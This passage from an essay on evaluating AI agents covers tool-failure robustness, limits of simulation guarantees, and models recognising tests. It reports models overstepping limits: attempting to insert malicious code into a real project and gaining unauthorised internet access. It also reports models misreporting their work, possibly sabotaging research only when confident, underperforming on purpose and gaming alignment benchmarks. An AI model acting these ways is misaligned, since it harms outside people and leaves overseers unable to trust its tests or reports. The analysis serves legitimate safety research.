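| | On altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

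Training on unaltered tasks raised all three models' accuracy on such tasks and lowered their accuracy after an error. The decreases are small for a test with 199 tasks, but they fit the general pattern that agents get no reward for handling tool failures if tools never fail in training.

The last row shows the effect of domain randomisation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues altered the requests, tool lists and descriptions in the training tasks but left out runtime errors. The agent still handled those errors better than the version trained on unaltered tasks. It had apparently learned to persist, since cases where it gave up without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462.

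One of the six simulated errors is a refusal of access. The scorer gives full credit for calling the right tool again, though an owner might prefer the agent to stop and ask. As with the delivery robot, a policy with a higher reward score isn't necessarily safer.

Real users would not necessarily see a 30-point drop, because real tools don't fail on every first call. But real tasks can involve many calls. The accuracy of o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 43.3% after an error, a relative loss of 39%. If a service fails on 2% of calls and each failure has a 39% chance of ruining the task, about a third of 50-call tasks would fail for this reason alone.

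### Which guarantees carry over

The simulation lemma and robust planning need a distance between environments, and there is no agreed one for software services. Total variation distance treats two replies as entirely different if their timestamps differ, so it is often close to 1. Wasserstein distance needs a measure of how far apart two texts are. Counting changed characters would not work, because rewording a request may change many characters but nothing important, while changing one digit in a date can lead to a booking on the wrong train. A designer can list likely failures and test the agent on each, but the results cover only those failures.

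A developer can bound an agent's failure rate by testing it on a sample of deployment tasks, without measuring how far the deployment environment is from the simulation. If the agent completes all of 300 tasks drawn at random from those it will face, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. Such a sample is hard to draw. A developer can use recent user requests, but people give a more capable agent different work, so releasing the agent changes the distribution of tasks.

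Dejavu's method of testing a new policy on an old policy's recordings needs the probability of each action, and a language model gives the exact probability of every token, the word fragment it writes at each step. But the importance weights multiply across tokens. If the new model gives each of 2,000 recorded tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the weight is $1.01^{2000}$, or about 440 million, and capping it would discard almost all of the estimate.

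Shields are easier to adapt. Liu and colleagues point to ShieldAgent, a separate agent that checks each tool call against formal rules before it runs. A rule can reliably block payments above a fixed limit, but a rule that recognises a misleading email is much harder to write. The guarantee covers only harms that the rules describe correctly.

### Agents that recognise a test

Any prediction from test results assumes that the agent will act the same way after release. A language model may recognise a test from invented names or an implausibly convenient set-up, and behave differently as a result. Goal misgeneralisation could cause this without any plan to deceive, if training rewarded good conduct only in settings that look like tests.

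Suppose the agent's action depends only on what it has seen so far, and let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between what it sees in tests and in deployment. The probability of a harmful action can then be at most $\tau$ higher in deployment than in tests. Given an equal mix of test and deployment cases, the best possible detector would tell them apart correctly with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. If it is right 80% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6, and an agent that never acts harmfully in tests could still do so in up to 60% of real cases. For $\tau$ to be at most 0.01, the best detector must be right no more than 50.5% of the time. Evaluators can show that $\tau$ is large by building a good detector, but failing to build one doesn't show that $\tau$ is small.

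An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, so 9 in 43 does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

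Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which suggests that this belief did not cause the attacks. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

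Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The replays alone can't settle this, because either one would lead to fewer attacks in a test.

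An agent can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models were in effect deployed during testing, before anyone had decided to release them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

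### Evaluations before release

Without a proof, developers rely on tests of the finished model. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) names two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

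This is a good argument for such tests. They examine the actual model and can cover behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a cost function. In this case a bad result led OpenAI to stop a release, and a theorem about simplified dynamics would have given it no reason to do so. Comparing a model with its predecessor on the same tasks also avoids having to decide what an absolute score means.

Passing a simulated safety test is weaker evidence about how a model will behave in deployment than failing one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage research and found no confirmed instances. But AISI acknowledges that these tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

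Repeated testing brings back simulation optimisation bias, because if a developer adjusts a model until it passes, the final score partly reflects the quirks of the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Tests that the developer never uses to guide training would reduce this bias, but a model could still recognise them as tests.

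### Risk reports

A risk report combines test results with other evidence in a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists doubts, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

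Part of the evidence is experience with earlier models, but this evidence is limited. If a company has made 20 models and none was severely misaligned, the next model's chance of severe misalignment could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes all the models are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas successive models are related and each is usually more capable than the last. The argument therefore needs other support, and readers have to judge how much each piece adds.

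The evaluation group METR made such a judgement in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as a best guess, the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

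Their review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Still, the review shows the main advantage of writing the argument down, which is that outsiders could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning for it.

The argument from limited capability is the part of the case closest to a worst-case guarantee. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do, its goals and its ability to recognise tests of them don't matter. But evaluators have to measure capability, and a model might deliberately underperform. The argument also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time with much greater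 access to internal data. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.
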